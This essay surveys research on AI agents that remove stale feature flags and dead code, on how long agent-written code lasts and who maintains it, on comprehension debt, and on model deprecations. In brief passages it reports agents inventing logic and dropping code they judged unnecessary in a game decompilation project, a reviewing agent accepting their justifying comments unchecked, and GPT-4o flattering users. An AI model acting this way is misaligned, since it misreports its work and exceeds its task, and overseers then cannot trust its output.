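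The researchers also examined one part of Meta where engineers had made 193 changes to remove dead code. They compared the three months before the cleanup with the three months after. The later period had 43% of the ordinary changes to the affected files but only 24% of the changes that caused outages. The median time to write a change fell by 41%. Teams may have chosen these files during an unusually bad period, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the cleanup.

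If the gains are real, many of them go to the people who still work on those files, so a team has its own reason to delete dead code. That reason doesn't apply to a script that nobody edits.

### AI that removes old flags

Removing a flag is harder than deleting an unused library, because the code around the flag still runs. A programmer has to replace the flag with its final value, keep the behavior users now see, delete the alternative, and correct any tests that expected both.

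*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes using Google's Gemini model to remove stale experiment flags from code. Google runs thousands of experiments on its products, and its systems can list flags whose values haven't changed for a long time. Developers previously had to remove these flags by hand because an existing tool handled only C++ and missed some cases.

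In the new process, an ordinary code search finds the flag. Tests often refer to the flag by a slightly different name, so the model first marks those references. It then deletes the flag from the code and the tests, and automatic checks confirm that the program still works. Tests that cover several flags are difficult for both models and people, and Google sometimes leaves them to a human reviewer. Nikolov and colleagues don't say how many flags the process has removed. In one of Google's other AI projects, reviewers were the bottleneck, and the company limited how many changes it sent them each week. AI can therefore make a deletion easier to propose, but someone still has to spend time approving it.

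In *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chandratre and Datar (2026) provide the figures that Google doesn't. They work for DoorDash, a delivery company with more than 56,000 flags across about 623 code repositories, where staff create about 2,300 new flags each month. In May 2026, 1,659 flags were stale by DoorDash's definition, meaning that the code still referred to them but nobody had modified them for 90 days, and nobody had retired them or listed them as exceptions.

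DoorDash already opened a ticket for each stale flag and assigned it to the flag's creator, so a lack of recorded owners can't explain the backlog. Uber's removal tool, Piranha, didn't suit DoorDash's code, because a flag's name, the request for its value and the behavior it controls are usually in different files.

The company's AI system works in two stages. An agent reads the ticket, looks up the flag's current value in the live product and finds every file that mentions the flag. The agent checks the live value because the default in the code may be out of date. If DoorDash abandoned a feature, for example, the cleanup should delete that feature, not switch it on for everyone. An engineer checks the proposed value of each flag before the work continues.

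A second agent then removes the flag in a separate copy of the code, corrects the tests and runs them. Tests must cover at least 95% of the changed lines. If everything passes, the agent submits the change to the flag's owner for review. Each agent has a one-hour limit.

The study covers the 50 most recent flags the system had processed by mid-April 2026. Engineers accepted 31 of the removals unchanged and 14 after minor revisions, so 45 (90%) were usable. The other five needed substantial help from an engineer. The system succeeded with all six simple flags, 17 of the 18 moderately complex ones, and 22 of the 26 complex ones. In every failure, the agent removed most of the unwanted code but missed one or two links in a long chain of functions, much as models in the deletion experiments often left something behind. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the changes.

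On average, each flag took 13.8 minutes and $4.79 in AI model fees. DoorDash engineers estimate that the same job takes one to two hours by hand, but nobody timed it.

### Clearing the backlog

Clearing all 1,659 stale flags by hand, at one to two hours each, would take 1,659 to 3,318 hours, or very roughly one to two years of work for one engineer. The AI agents would take about 382 hours of running time and cost about $7,950 in fees. Four agents running in parallel could finish in about four days.

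That leaves out the engineers' work. The comparison below assumes that checking a flag's value and reviewing the result takes 10 minutes, that one removal in ten fails and then takes as long as it would by hand, and that an hour of an engineer's time costs $100.

| | By hand | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' time | 1,659 to 3,318 hours | about 440 to 610 hours |
| AI fees | none | about $7,950 |
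| Total cost | $166,000 to $332,000 | about $52,000 to $69,000 |

The AI route is much cheaper, but engineers' time would account for more than four fifths of its cost. The table also slightly understates the agents' savings, because it leaves out the time needed to review changes that engineers write by hand.

Chandratre and Datar argue that the backlog grows faster than teams can clear it, since DoorDash creates 2,300 flags a month. But that figure doesn't show how many flags go stale. If every new flag went stale and nobody removed any, a backlog of 1,659 would build up in about three weeks. DoorDash has had flags for much longer than that, so either engineers already remove or retire many of them, or many don't meet the company's definition of stale.

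If every flag eventually has to go, DoorDash needs to remove about 2,300 a month to keep the total steady. Removing them by hand would take 2,300 to 4,600 hours a month, the work of about 14 to 29 full-time engineers. With the agents, under the same assumptions as before, it would take four or five engineers and about $11,000 in fees. The study doesn't report how many flags DoorDash removes each month, so it's unclear whether the total has begun to shrink. GitLab's history shows both rates, with an average of 55.5 flags added and 49 removed each month.

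The number of stale flags at DoorDash a year from now would be good evidence about why they persist. If it falls sharply, the time needed to remove flags was probably the main obstacle. If hundreds of proposed removals are still waiting for approval, the obstacle was more likely that owners gain little from reviewing them, or fear the blame if something breaks. DoorDash may automate some approvals before then. Chandratre and Datar suggest letting the system approve low-risk removals itself, such as those of simple on-off flags that are on for everyone and whose default in the code matches the live value.

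### Why these tools would keep the weekly report

Google, Meta and DoorDash all have central tools and detailed usage records. A company whose scripts are scattered across laptops and shared drives would have to find out what it has before it could copy their approach. Employees of the three companies also wrote the accounts of their own deletion programs, and a company whose deletion tool found little or broke something important would be less likely to publish the results.

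Even at these companies, the weekly report would probably survive, because its Monday runs would count as use. It can also prevent the deletion of other code and data that nobody needs, since a system like Sensenmann would keep every library the script uses and a system like SCARF would keep the sales table it reads. Meta's tool won't delete data even if the only reference to it is in an old debugging script that nobody runs.

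Flags are also much simpler than business processes. DoorDash can look up a flag's current value, and its tests will catch many mistakes. No such record or test covers the manager's budget spreadsheet. A log of opened emails would help, but it could also mislead, because people who don't want the report still waste time opening it. All 20 recipients would look like users until somebody asked whether they wanted it.

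## Code written by AI agents: who maintains it and who understands it

When the analyst in the sales department left, the company lost the only person who knew why the weekly report omits refunds. An analyst who has an AI agent write the script might never know why. But an agent could also repair the script whenever the database team renames a column, so the analyst's departure might matter less. Agents already write a lot of code. Google says AI produces 75% of its new code, as Xia and Miller (2026) note in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* Researchers have begun to trace what happens to such code in open-source projects, whose full histories are public, and to test how well developers understand it.

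### How long agent-written code lasts

GitClear, a company that analyzes code changes, reported that programmers were revising or undoing more of their new code within two weeks as AI assistants spread. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested whether code written by AI agents is short-lived. They followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 contributions had added to 215 open-source projects. AI agents made about half of the contributions, and people working on the same projects made the rest. The researchers counted a line as surviving until a later change altered or deleted it.

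Like the researchers who timed feature flags, they used survival analysis, following the lines until the end of 2025. They compared the two groups with a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which lines that haven't yet changed do so, and the ratio is the hazard for agents' lines divided by the hazard for people's. If 2% of the surviving human lines change in a week, a ratio of 0.83 means about 1.7% of the surviving agent lines do. They compared lines only within the same project because some projects change much faster than others.

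When every contribution counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. By the end of 2025, 28% of agents' lines and 34.5% of people's had changed. When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The second result differs because it describes a typical line rather than a typical contribution, and a few enormous contributions dominate any count of lines. The largest human contribution added more than 34,000 lines.

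Agent code as a whole did not change significantly sooner than human code in any version of the analysis. In the first two weeks, the period that worried GitClear, the two changed at almost the same rate. Agent code then changed more slowly, and after 90 days the ratio of its rate to that of human code was 0.65. The files agents worked on explain about a quarter of the difference. Timing may explain more, because most contributions from tools like GitHub Copilot arrived later in 2025 than the human ones. When the researchers compared only contributions from the same project and month, the ratio for those tools was 0.96, but this estimate is imprecise because few projects had both kinds in the same month.

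The same three researchers then examined how much the answer depends on method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 versions of the analysis, all run on the same contributions. The versions differed in how they tracked a line of code, which files they included, what counted as a change, and whether they compared code within projects or across them. Half covered tools that a developer directs (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), and half covered Devin, which the company Cognition offers as an autonomous engineer.

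| Agent code from | Lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that a developer directs | 24 versions | 19 versions | 1 version |
| Devin | 1 version | 40 versions | 3 versions |

For the directed tools, the choice of method changed the size of the effect but rarely its direction, and 42 of the 44 estimates were below 1. The researchers also shuffled the authorship labels, and the results favored agent code more often with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Most of the effect came from Copilot.

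Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner than human code depended mainly on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. Lines in the same project often change together, for example when someone reformats a folder, so a thousand such changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of the 22 versions of the analysis that compared across projects, but in only three once the researchers allowed for this grouping, no more than when the labels were shuffled. A single contribution also supplied 41.7% of Devin's lines. Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, so a comparison within projects could have detected a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

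A program that tracks lines by their position in a file can report that a line changed when somebody only inserted another line above it. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes that such a program reported were real, compared with 99% for a program that tracked the line itself.

Agents' code from 2025 therefore doesn't seem to be disposable, but it isn't necessarily good. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) point out that developers may leave an AI-generated file alone because it works, because they find it hard to understand, or because nothing uses it. The weekly report would count as surviving code simply because nobody edits it. Survival also depends heavily on how often a file was already being changed. Given one agent-edited file that later changed and one that didn't, a model using only the files' size and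 recent history could pick the one that changed about 78% of the time, compared with about 70% for a model using the code itself.

### Whether agent code needs more fixes

Rahman and colleagues found that bug fixes made up a similar share of the changes to agents' lines (35.6%) and people's lines (32.5%). If agent code survived only because nobody had found its faults yet, the gap should be larger.

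Xia and Miller followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and reached a different conclusion. They found no clear difference in how soon agents' and people's code changed overall (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines received corrective changes, which include bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, at a 49% higher rate. The absolute gap is small. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

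People did some of the corrective work. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a human developer's change the following month was a correction were about 9% higher. The agents' code may not have caused the extra corrections, because a rushed team might both use agents more and make more mistakes. Projects that accepted more contributions without review also changed agents' lines more often, relative to people's. This would fit with skipped reviews saving work now and creating it later, but review and the five other project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

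The two teams may disagree partly because they sorted changes differently. Programmers attach a short message to each change, and a simple program can classify changes by searching for words like "fix". In their reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues cite a change whose message begins with "fix" but which only tidied the code's style. They applied a version of Xia and Miller's design to their own data and got a hazard ratio for corrections of 0.68 with keyword labels and 1.37 with labels from AI models, though neither result was statistically significant. The AI models' labels agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, and the keyword labels did much worse. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the changes to either kind of code fix a defect.

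That doesn't refute Xia and Miller's finding, since they used a better classifier than simple keyword rules and checked it against 100 hand-labeled changes. A third study, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), avoided the problem by looking for repairs of specific contributions. It searched for later contributions that edited the same files within 30 days, and used an AI model to judge whether each one fixed something the earlier contribution had introduced. A human checked a sample of the fixes the model identified and confirmed 90% of them. Within the 30 days, 3.7% of agents' contributions and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents' contributions.

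Agent code from this period therefore probably needed fixing somewhat more often than human code. The more reliable of the two labels in the reanalysis supports this, as do the two studies that found a clear difference. But more than 95% of agents' contributions had no verified fix within a month.

### Who does the upkeep

To find out who maintains agents' code, Sawada and colleagues followed 508 agent-created files and 508 human-created files from the same 100 projects for at least six months. People made 83% of the 1,543 later changes to the agents' files. They most often added features (22% of all changes to those files), while bug fixes made up 12%. The researchers identified agents by their account names, so a developer who submitted AI-written code under their own name would count as a person.

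Rahman and colleagues found a similar result in their 2026 reanalysis. People made 87.7% of the changes to lines of code written by agents, or 83.7% if changes that credit an agent as co-author count as the agent's.

The study of specific repairs seems to show the opposite. Of the 263 verified fixes to agents' contributions, 69.6% came from the agent that made the contribution, 27.4% from people, and the rest from other agents and bots. Copilot supplied 95% of the fixes to its own contributions, while people supplied 38% of the fixes to Codex's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own work.

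| Study | What it counted | Share from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (reanalysis) | Changes to agents' lines, over at least five months | 12% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Changes to files that agents created, over at least six months | 17% |
| Xia and Miller | Agents' lines that somebody changed or deleted, over up to 13 months | Nearly half |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes to agents' contributions, within 30 days | 73% |

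These results are compatible because verified fixes are only a small part of later work. Among 1,000 agent contributions, we would expect about 58 verified fixes in the first month, about 41 of them from the same agent. People could still do most of the other work, such as adding features and adapting the code to changes elsewhere.

Many early changes may also be part of the original job. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of them and found that 14 continued the same task or belonged to a series of similar ones. Someone who notices a fault in work they have just accepted from an agent can ask the agent to correct it. The analyst did much the same in the script's first few weeks. These early repairs don't show who will maintain the code two years later, when whoever gave the agent the task may have moved on.

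Xia and Miller's higher figure is harder to explain. They count a change as an agent's if it lists an agent as co-author, even when a developer worked on it too, and they chose projects where agents were active for months. Their data run to May 2026, whereas the other three studies follow contributions agents made before August 2025. Agents may have taken over more of the upkeep in the meantime, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

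"The same agent" also means only the same product. Thousands of people use Copilot, so one developer may ask it to repair code that another requested. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that the terms of service for coding agents consistently make the human user legally responsible for the result. An agent can therefore do the upkeep without the code having an owner in any useful sense, because somebody still has to decide whether the code is worth maintaining.

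Rahman and colleagues suggest that ownership might explain why code from Copilot and Codex lasted longer than Devin's in their first study. A developer on the project starts each Copilot or Codex task and reviews the result, and may feel responsible for it. Devin takes tasks from a whole team, so responsibility may be less clear. This explanation is untested because the researchers didn't measure ownership. The difference itself may not exist, since Devin's code also lasted longer than human code among contributions accepted after mid-May 2025. The researchers plan to survey the developers, which would be a better test.

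All of this evidence comes from open-source projects active enough for both people and agents to work on them. A sales department's private scripts may get far less attention.

### Three kinds of debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team runs and the code its members can explain. Ward Cunningham began to talk about debt because of a program that didn't reflect everything its programmers had learned about their subject. Comprehension debt is the reverse, because the program contains more than its programmers understand.

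*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) distinguishes three problems that people tend to confuse. Technical debt is in the code and makes it harder to change. Cognitive debt grows as a team loses its shared understanding of how the system works. Intent debt arises when nobody has recorded the system's goals, its constraints or the reasons for its design. Storey also distinguishes cognitive debt from "comprehension debt", the gap between what developers can produce with AI and what they understand.

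The weekly report has all three kinds of debt. Its missing tests are technical debt. Nobody left in the department can explain how it works, which is cognitive debt. The analyst never wrote down why it leaves out refunds, which is intent debt. A capable AI agent could write the tests and explain the code line by line, but it couldn't recover the reason for leaving out refunds if only the analyst ever knew it. Storey argues that people should record intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later can be impossible.

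AI might reduce the first kind of debt while adding to the other two. Agents can write tests and reorganize messy code, but they also tend to leave unneeded code in place. Developers who accept finished code skip the effort that would have led them to understand it. Storey also warns against having AI write the documentation, because a team can then appear to understand a system that nobody has studied.

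Storey's main example is a team of students building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unexpected parts of their software. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. One team can't show how common this is, or whether the students would have done better without AI.

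One symptom Storey lists is reluctance to change the system. If this reluctance is common, comprehension debt could make agent code last longer in survival studies, and code would look more successful the less people understood it. A study could test this by recording whether each surviving file is still in use and asking developers to explain a sample of them.

### What practitioners report

Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who build AI agents for software engineering, then surveyed 80 others (*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 2026). Most of the interviewees also used such agents in their own work, and 16 of the 20 said they now produced code faster. One had not personally written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines, or over 750 per working day.

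Code arrives at these organizations faster than developers can review and understand it. Lyu and colleagues describe teams that put off understanding the code and later rely on AI to maintain it. Such a team has to hand a fault back to an agent and can judge the repair mainly by running regression tests, which check that what worked before still works.

Such tests check only the behavior that someone thought to test. Suppose a weekly report leaves out refunds on purpose, and an agent takes this for a mistake and adds them. If no test covers refunds, every test will still pass. In the interviews, 18 of the 20 participants said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Some described treating existing tests as the standard because they were available, even when incomplete or out of date.

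One participant said that developers often share project knowledge only in conversation, so anyone who wants to know why a piece of code looks the way it does has to ask whoever wrote it. An agent can retrieve only what somebody has written down, so teams were turning recurring lessons into written instructions for their agents. This may give developers a better reason to document their work than helping an unknown successor did, because the agent uses the instructions right away.

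Another response is to keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure, and have AI rebuild the code when needed, which Lyu and colleagues call regenerative software. Understanding the old code would matter less, but the specification would have to cover refunds.

These interviewees build the agents they discussed, and 15 worked for large technology companies, so they may have better tools and more faith in AI than most. The survey covered a wider group, but 55 of its 80 respondents came through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform.

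*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) collects opinions from 76 blog posts, company articles, online discussions and similar sources. The writers of these sources described developers losing their understanding of the code without noticing, while the code worked and the tests passed. They also reported harder debugging and knowledge fragmented across the team. To prevent this, they recommended keeping changes small enough to review, recording the reasons for decisions, and using "comprehension gates", presumably points at which developers must show that they understand the code before going on.

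The review measures the debt against the understanding that people need for current or future work. By that standard, it doesn't matter if nobody understands a script that will never need changing, just as technical debt does little harm in code that nobody edits. But a company can't always tell in advance which scripts will never need changing.

The review doesn't show how common the problem is. The researchers searched for phrases like "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who were already worried. Many of the accounts were responses to a post by Storey, who co-wrote the review. The researchers left out sources that merely repeated Storey's position, but the rest are still not independent of it.

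### Searching for planted errors

An experiment can measure understanding more directly than interviews. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small programming tasks, such as calculating a customer's invoice. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

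Participants didn't know that the researchers would later test their understanding. The researchers planted four errors in each of a participant's own programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five in a ready-made program for the third task. Participants then had to find the errors without outside help.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
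| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

(The last row adjusts for differences between tasks and participants.)

People therefore understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's code they hadn't seen before. The first difference is only just statistically significant, while the second is clear. People evidently learn something about code by asking for it, judging it and fitting it into a program.

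Memory accounts for part of the gap. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. They took the test in the same session, while their memory was fresh. An analyst who returns to a script after two years will have forgotten much of it whether or not AI helped write it, so the advantage of writing it alone might shrink.

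In this experiment, AI saved far more time than it lost. Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program alone and 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer with AI. But they also missed about a third of an error more per program when using AI. If those errors turned up later, AI would still save time overall unless each one wasted more than about 28 minutes. An analyst who writes the weekly report this way saves about ten minutes, but the manager whose budget depends on the report's total may have to deal with the missed error.

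People who copied more of the task description into their prompts to the AI, and kept more of the code it generated, took longer to find errors. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who found a task difficult may have relied on the AI more, so heavy use may not have caused their poorer understanding.

Participants who said they understood a program better also tended to find its errors faster, which is mildly reassuring given Storey's concern that teams overestimate their understanding. Still, 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood both of their programs equally well. Ten participants said they checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

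The programs were tiny, and the participants used a chat assistant running a fairly small model, not an agent that edits a whole project. The gap may be wider with agents. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for.

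## Would the same incentives keep AI-maintained workflows running?

An AI-maintained workflow is an automated process whose faults AI agents mostly diagnose and repair. The weekly report would become one if the company let an agent fix the script whenever it failed. No published study seems to have followed such workflows for long enough to count how many outlive their usefulness, but there is an argument that many will:

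1. AI makes automation cheap to build, so organizations build more of it. (Observed)
2. Agents repair breakages that once forced a person to review the automation. (Plausible)
3. People stop learning how the process works. (Plausible)
4. Removing the automation then requires knowledge that nobody has. (Untested)

The evidence is strongest for the first step. At one organization in the study by Lyu and colleagues, AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month. A participant there couldn't say what the extra code was worth. More code doesn't always mean more workflows, but a script that takes ten minutes to write is worth building even if it saves its builder very little time.

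Some participants also described burdens on other people. One said that a developer who produces code quickly with AI can slow down the whole team, and another complained that people were leaving reviewers to do the checking that they should have done on their own code. But a third, who had put off understanding code that worked, said the person who eventually suffers "is still yourself".

As the second step assumes, agents do repair code that people don't understand, although only 54% of the practitioners Lyu and colleagues surveyed rated this an effective response, the lowest figure for any of 12 practices. The step also assumes that breakages used to lead to reviews, which is a guess. When the database team renamed a column, the analyst spent ten minutes on a repair and had no reason to ask who read the report. After the analyst left, the same breakage would have stopped the report until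 somebody cared enough to fix it. If nobody did, the report would have ended without anyone having to investigate it. An agent that repairs the script removes this accidental test of whether anyone wants the report.

The closest evidence for the third step comes from the IT services firm whose accountants lost their skills while ordinary software did the work, and from the experiment in which people understood AI-assisted code less well than their own. Neither involved a process that agents had maintained for years. The fourth step is the most doubtful, because an agent that can repair a script can probably explain most of it too.

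### Thirty-six seconds a week

Suppose, again with invented numbers, the manager who used the weekly report now gets the figures elsewhere, so the report is worthless. The 20 recipients together still lose 104 hours a year to it, and removing it still takes an expected 25 hours, including 10 for the 5% risk of a failure.

Agents then take over the upkeep. They repair the script, explain why its total differs from the other system's, and answer most questions about it. The time people spend on the report falls from 2 hours a week to 0.2 hours, or 36 seconds per person. An agent also does most of the investigation, which now takes a person 1 hour. The expected time lost to a failure stays at 10 hours, because the agent can't see every private spreadsheet that might use the report.

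| | No agents | Agents, same risk of failure | Agents, lower risk (0.5%) | Agents, higher risk (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours lost each year by keeping the report | 104 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Hours to investigate and remove it | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected hours lost to a failure | 10 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| Time for one recipient to recover the hours | 4.8 years | 21 years | 3.8 years | 156 years |
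| Time for the whole organization to recover them | 3 months | 1 year | 10 weeks | 8 years |

If the risk of failure stays the same, agents cut the expected time for removal from 25 hours to 11, but they cut the time the report wastes by nine tenths. A recipient who did all the removal work would therefore need about 21 years to recover the hours spent, up from about 5. Removal would still be worthwhile for a central team that counted everybody's hours, because the organization would recover the time in about a year.

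The result depends on whether agents also make failures rarer or easier to fix. If they cut the expected loss from 10 hours to less than 1.5, a recipient would recover the time sooner than before agents. That might happen if an agent could search the company's files for copies of the Monday total, or restore a missing report within minutes. But the loss could grow if nobody remembered how to compile the figures by hand. At a 40% risk, the organization would need almost eight years to recover the time and would probably do better to leave the report alone.

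A longer payback period isn't necessarily a problem. A report that wastes 10 hours a year deserves less attention than one that wastes 104, so the rival explanation becomes stronger as agents reduce the burden. The organization would lose more time than before only if it had more than ten times as many of these reports, or if they did harm that people didn't notice. In the earlier example, the 5% yearly chance of a serious mistake would add an expected 10 hours a year, about as much time as the recipients lose. Agents might make such mistakes more likely by keeping a report running with wrong figures when it would otherwise have stopped.

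### Rebuilding games from finished programs

Agents can help remove automation as well as repair it. For less than a dollar, they can trace who has worked on a resource. At DoorDash, they removed stale flags, and engineers could use 90% of the results. If agents can also recover understanding that people have lost, the fourth step of the argument fails.

The best evidence that they can comes from video games. Companies usually sell a game as a finished program and keep its source code, the version that programmers can read and edit, private. Hobbyists reconstruct the source code through decompilation. The strictest form, matching decompilation, requires the new code to produce a program that is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

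Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a site that hosted tools for reverse engineering video games, announced its closure in October 2026. The site's administrator said that reverse engineering even a moderately sized game used to take volunteers years. AI had made the work so much faster that the administrator considered the community side of it broken.

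TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* adds that volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the news, and that AI is largely finishing the last part. It also explains that the task suits agents because checking for a match with the original gives a clear pass or fail, so an agent can work for hours without a person grading the results. The same method can work wherever someone can compare old and new outputs, including a bank's overnight jobs.

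*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project without such a check, in which three AI agents worked on rebuilding a first-person shooter and a fourth reviewed their work. After a month, they had decompiled about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable.

But much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and removed parts they judged unnecessary. The reviewing agent had no exact definition of "correct", and when the others left comments justifying a change, it accepted the comments instead of checking the original game. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test comparing each rebuilt function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the functions eventually matched byte for byte.

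The two years of saved weekly reports allow a similar check. An agent could rebuild a lost script, run it on the old data and compare every total with the saved copies. Matching totals would show that the new script left out refunds, as the old one did.

The saved reports still wouldn't show why the analyst left refunds out, because they would be the same whether the omission was deliberate or a mistake. An agent could search old emails and tickets for the reason, but if it found none, it might guess. If it guesses that the omission was an error, adds refunds to the total and states the guess as fact in a comment, the next agent may accept the comment, as Heumann's reviewer did.

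A decision to retire a report also can't be checked against a known right answer, because a perfect copy of the report doesn't show whether anyone needs it. The closest substitute is a trial shutdown. At a 5% risk of failure, the one-month trial described earlier would cut the expected loss from 10 hours to about 1.5. The organization would then recover the time in about 12 weeks instead of a year, while a single recipient would again need nearly 5 years.

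This assumes somebody asks the agent to retire the report. Agents don't reliably clean up on their own. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, one participant found that an agent wrote a new version of some code and left the old one in place. A company could instruct its agents to look for unused workflows, but somebody has to give that instruction and deal with the results, and agents don't give any particular person a reason to do so, even though they reduce the work of removal.

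### When a provider withdraws the model

Even if agents repair every fault, other things, such as the bill, can interrupt a workflow. But if the agent that maintains the weekly report costs 50 cents a week, the company spends only $26 a year on it, too little for anyone to investigate. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how customers can export their usage by model and by API key, the code that a program uses to identify itself. The company can see which workflows are still using AI if each has its own key, but if 300 workflows share a key, it sees only their combined usage.

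An expired login stops a workflow more abruptly, and the person who renews it might ask what the workflow is for. But a company tired of these failures can let an agent renew logins too.

AI companies also withdraw old models, often within a year or two of release. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the model fail. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialized versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's general release on its AI platform and doesn't grant extensions.

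These withdrawals don't affect every workflow that AI maintains. If an agent wrote an ordinary script to produce the weekly report, the script doesn't use a model when it runs. Withdrawing the model would disable only the agent that repairs the script, and the report would keep arriving until the next renamed column broke it.

A workflow that uses an AI model can expire when that model is withdrawn. Make, a company whose customers connect online services into automated "scenarios", warned that scenarios using two Claude models would fail after June 15, 2026. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers to review the affected steps and choose a supported model. A scenario that nobody cared about would presumably have stopped, but people could follow the instructions without considering whether anyone still needed the scenario.

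Many of Microsoft's customers don't have to do even that much, because on its standard service they can have Microsoft switch them to a newer version automatically, either when it becomes the default or when the old one expires. When two versions of GPT-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. Customers who reserve computing capacity have to migrate themselves, and deployments that are opted out of automatic upgrades stop working when their version retires.

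An automatic upgrade keeps a workflow running, but Microsoft warns that the workflow may behave differently. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything", because an update can alter how an agent plans its work even if the team hasn't changed its own code. If a model writes the sales paragraph in a weekly report, its replacement might leave out something a manager relied on.

Agents could probably handle many of the other migrations without anyone noticing. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, and customers can ask Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the recommended replacement. OpenAI also advises customers to compare the old and new models on typical requests before switching, and an agent could run that comparison too. An agent with standing permission to do all this could keep a workflow running through repeated model withdrawals. It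 isn't known how many companies have set up their agents this way.

The providers email warnings, but the recipient may know nothing about the workflow. Microsoft, for instance, writes to the subscription's owners, who in a large company could be a central IT team that has never heard of the weekly report.

AI providers seem to retire models much more readily than other companies retire scripts, and the incentive explanation fits this contrast well. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A provider therefore saves money by withdrawing an old model, while its customers have to move to a new one. Some customers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, so those who want the model bear the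 cost of keeping it.

### Persistence without a plan

The weekly report can survive for years without any AI system wanting it to. An agent repairs the script because an error appeared, or changes the model because a shutdown date is approaching. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labor and thought. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep those citizens productive.

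If AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could then drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions. Nobody has to plan this, because companies and governments adopt AI for its immediate benefits, and those that refuse fall behind.

A script that stops unless somebody cares enough to repair it depends on people in much the same way. Once AI agents do the repairs, the script can keep running even if it is no use to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to invest less in human skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task. For example, a sales department might never teach its next analyst to compile the weekly figures, and would then depend on the automated report even while other staff still remembered how to do without it.

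The comparison has limits. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose the power to change course, but a department head can still cancel the weekly report with one message. Competition should also put some pressure on companies to stop paying for useless work, though 10 hours a year is probably too little to matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a theoretical argument and doesn't show that people are already losing control of ordinary workflows.

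*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. That objection matters less for the weekly report because today's agents can already repair a simple script.

An AI model's behavior can also protect it from retirement unintentionally. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that GPT-4o catered to people so well that its users resisted its withdrawal. OpenAI has nevertheless scheduled two of the remaining versions for shutdown in January 2027.

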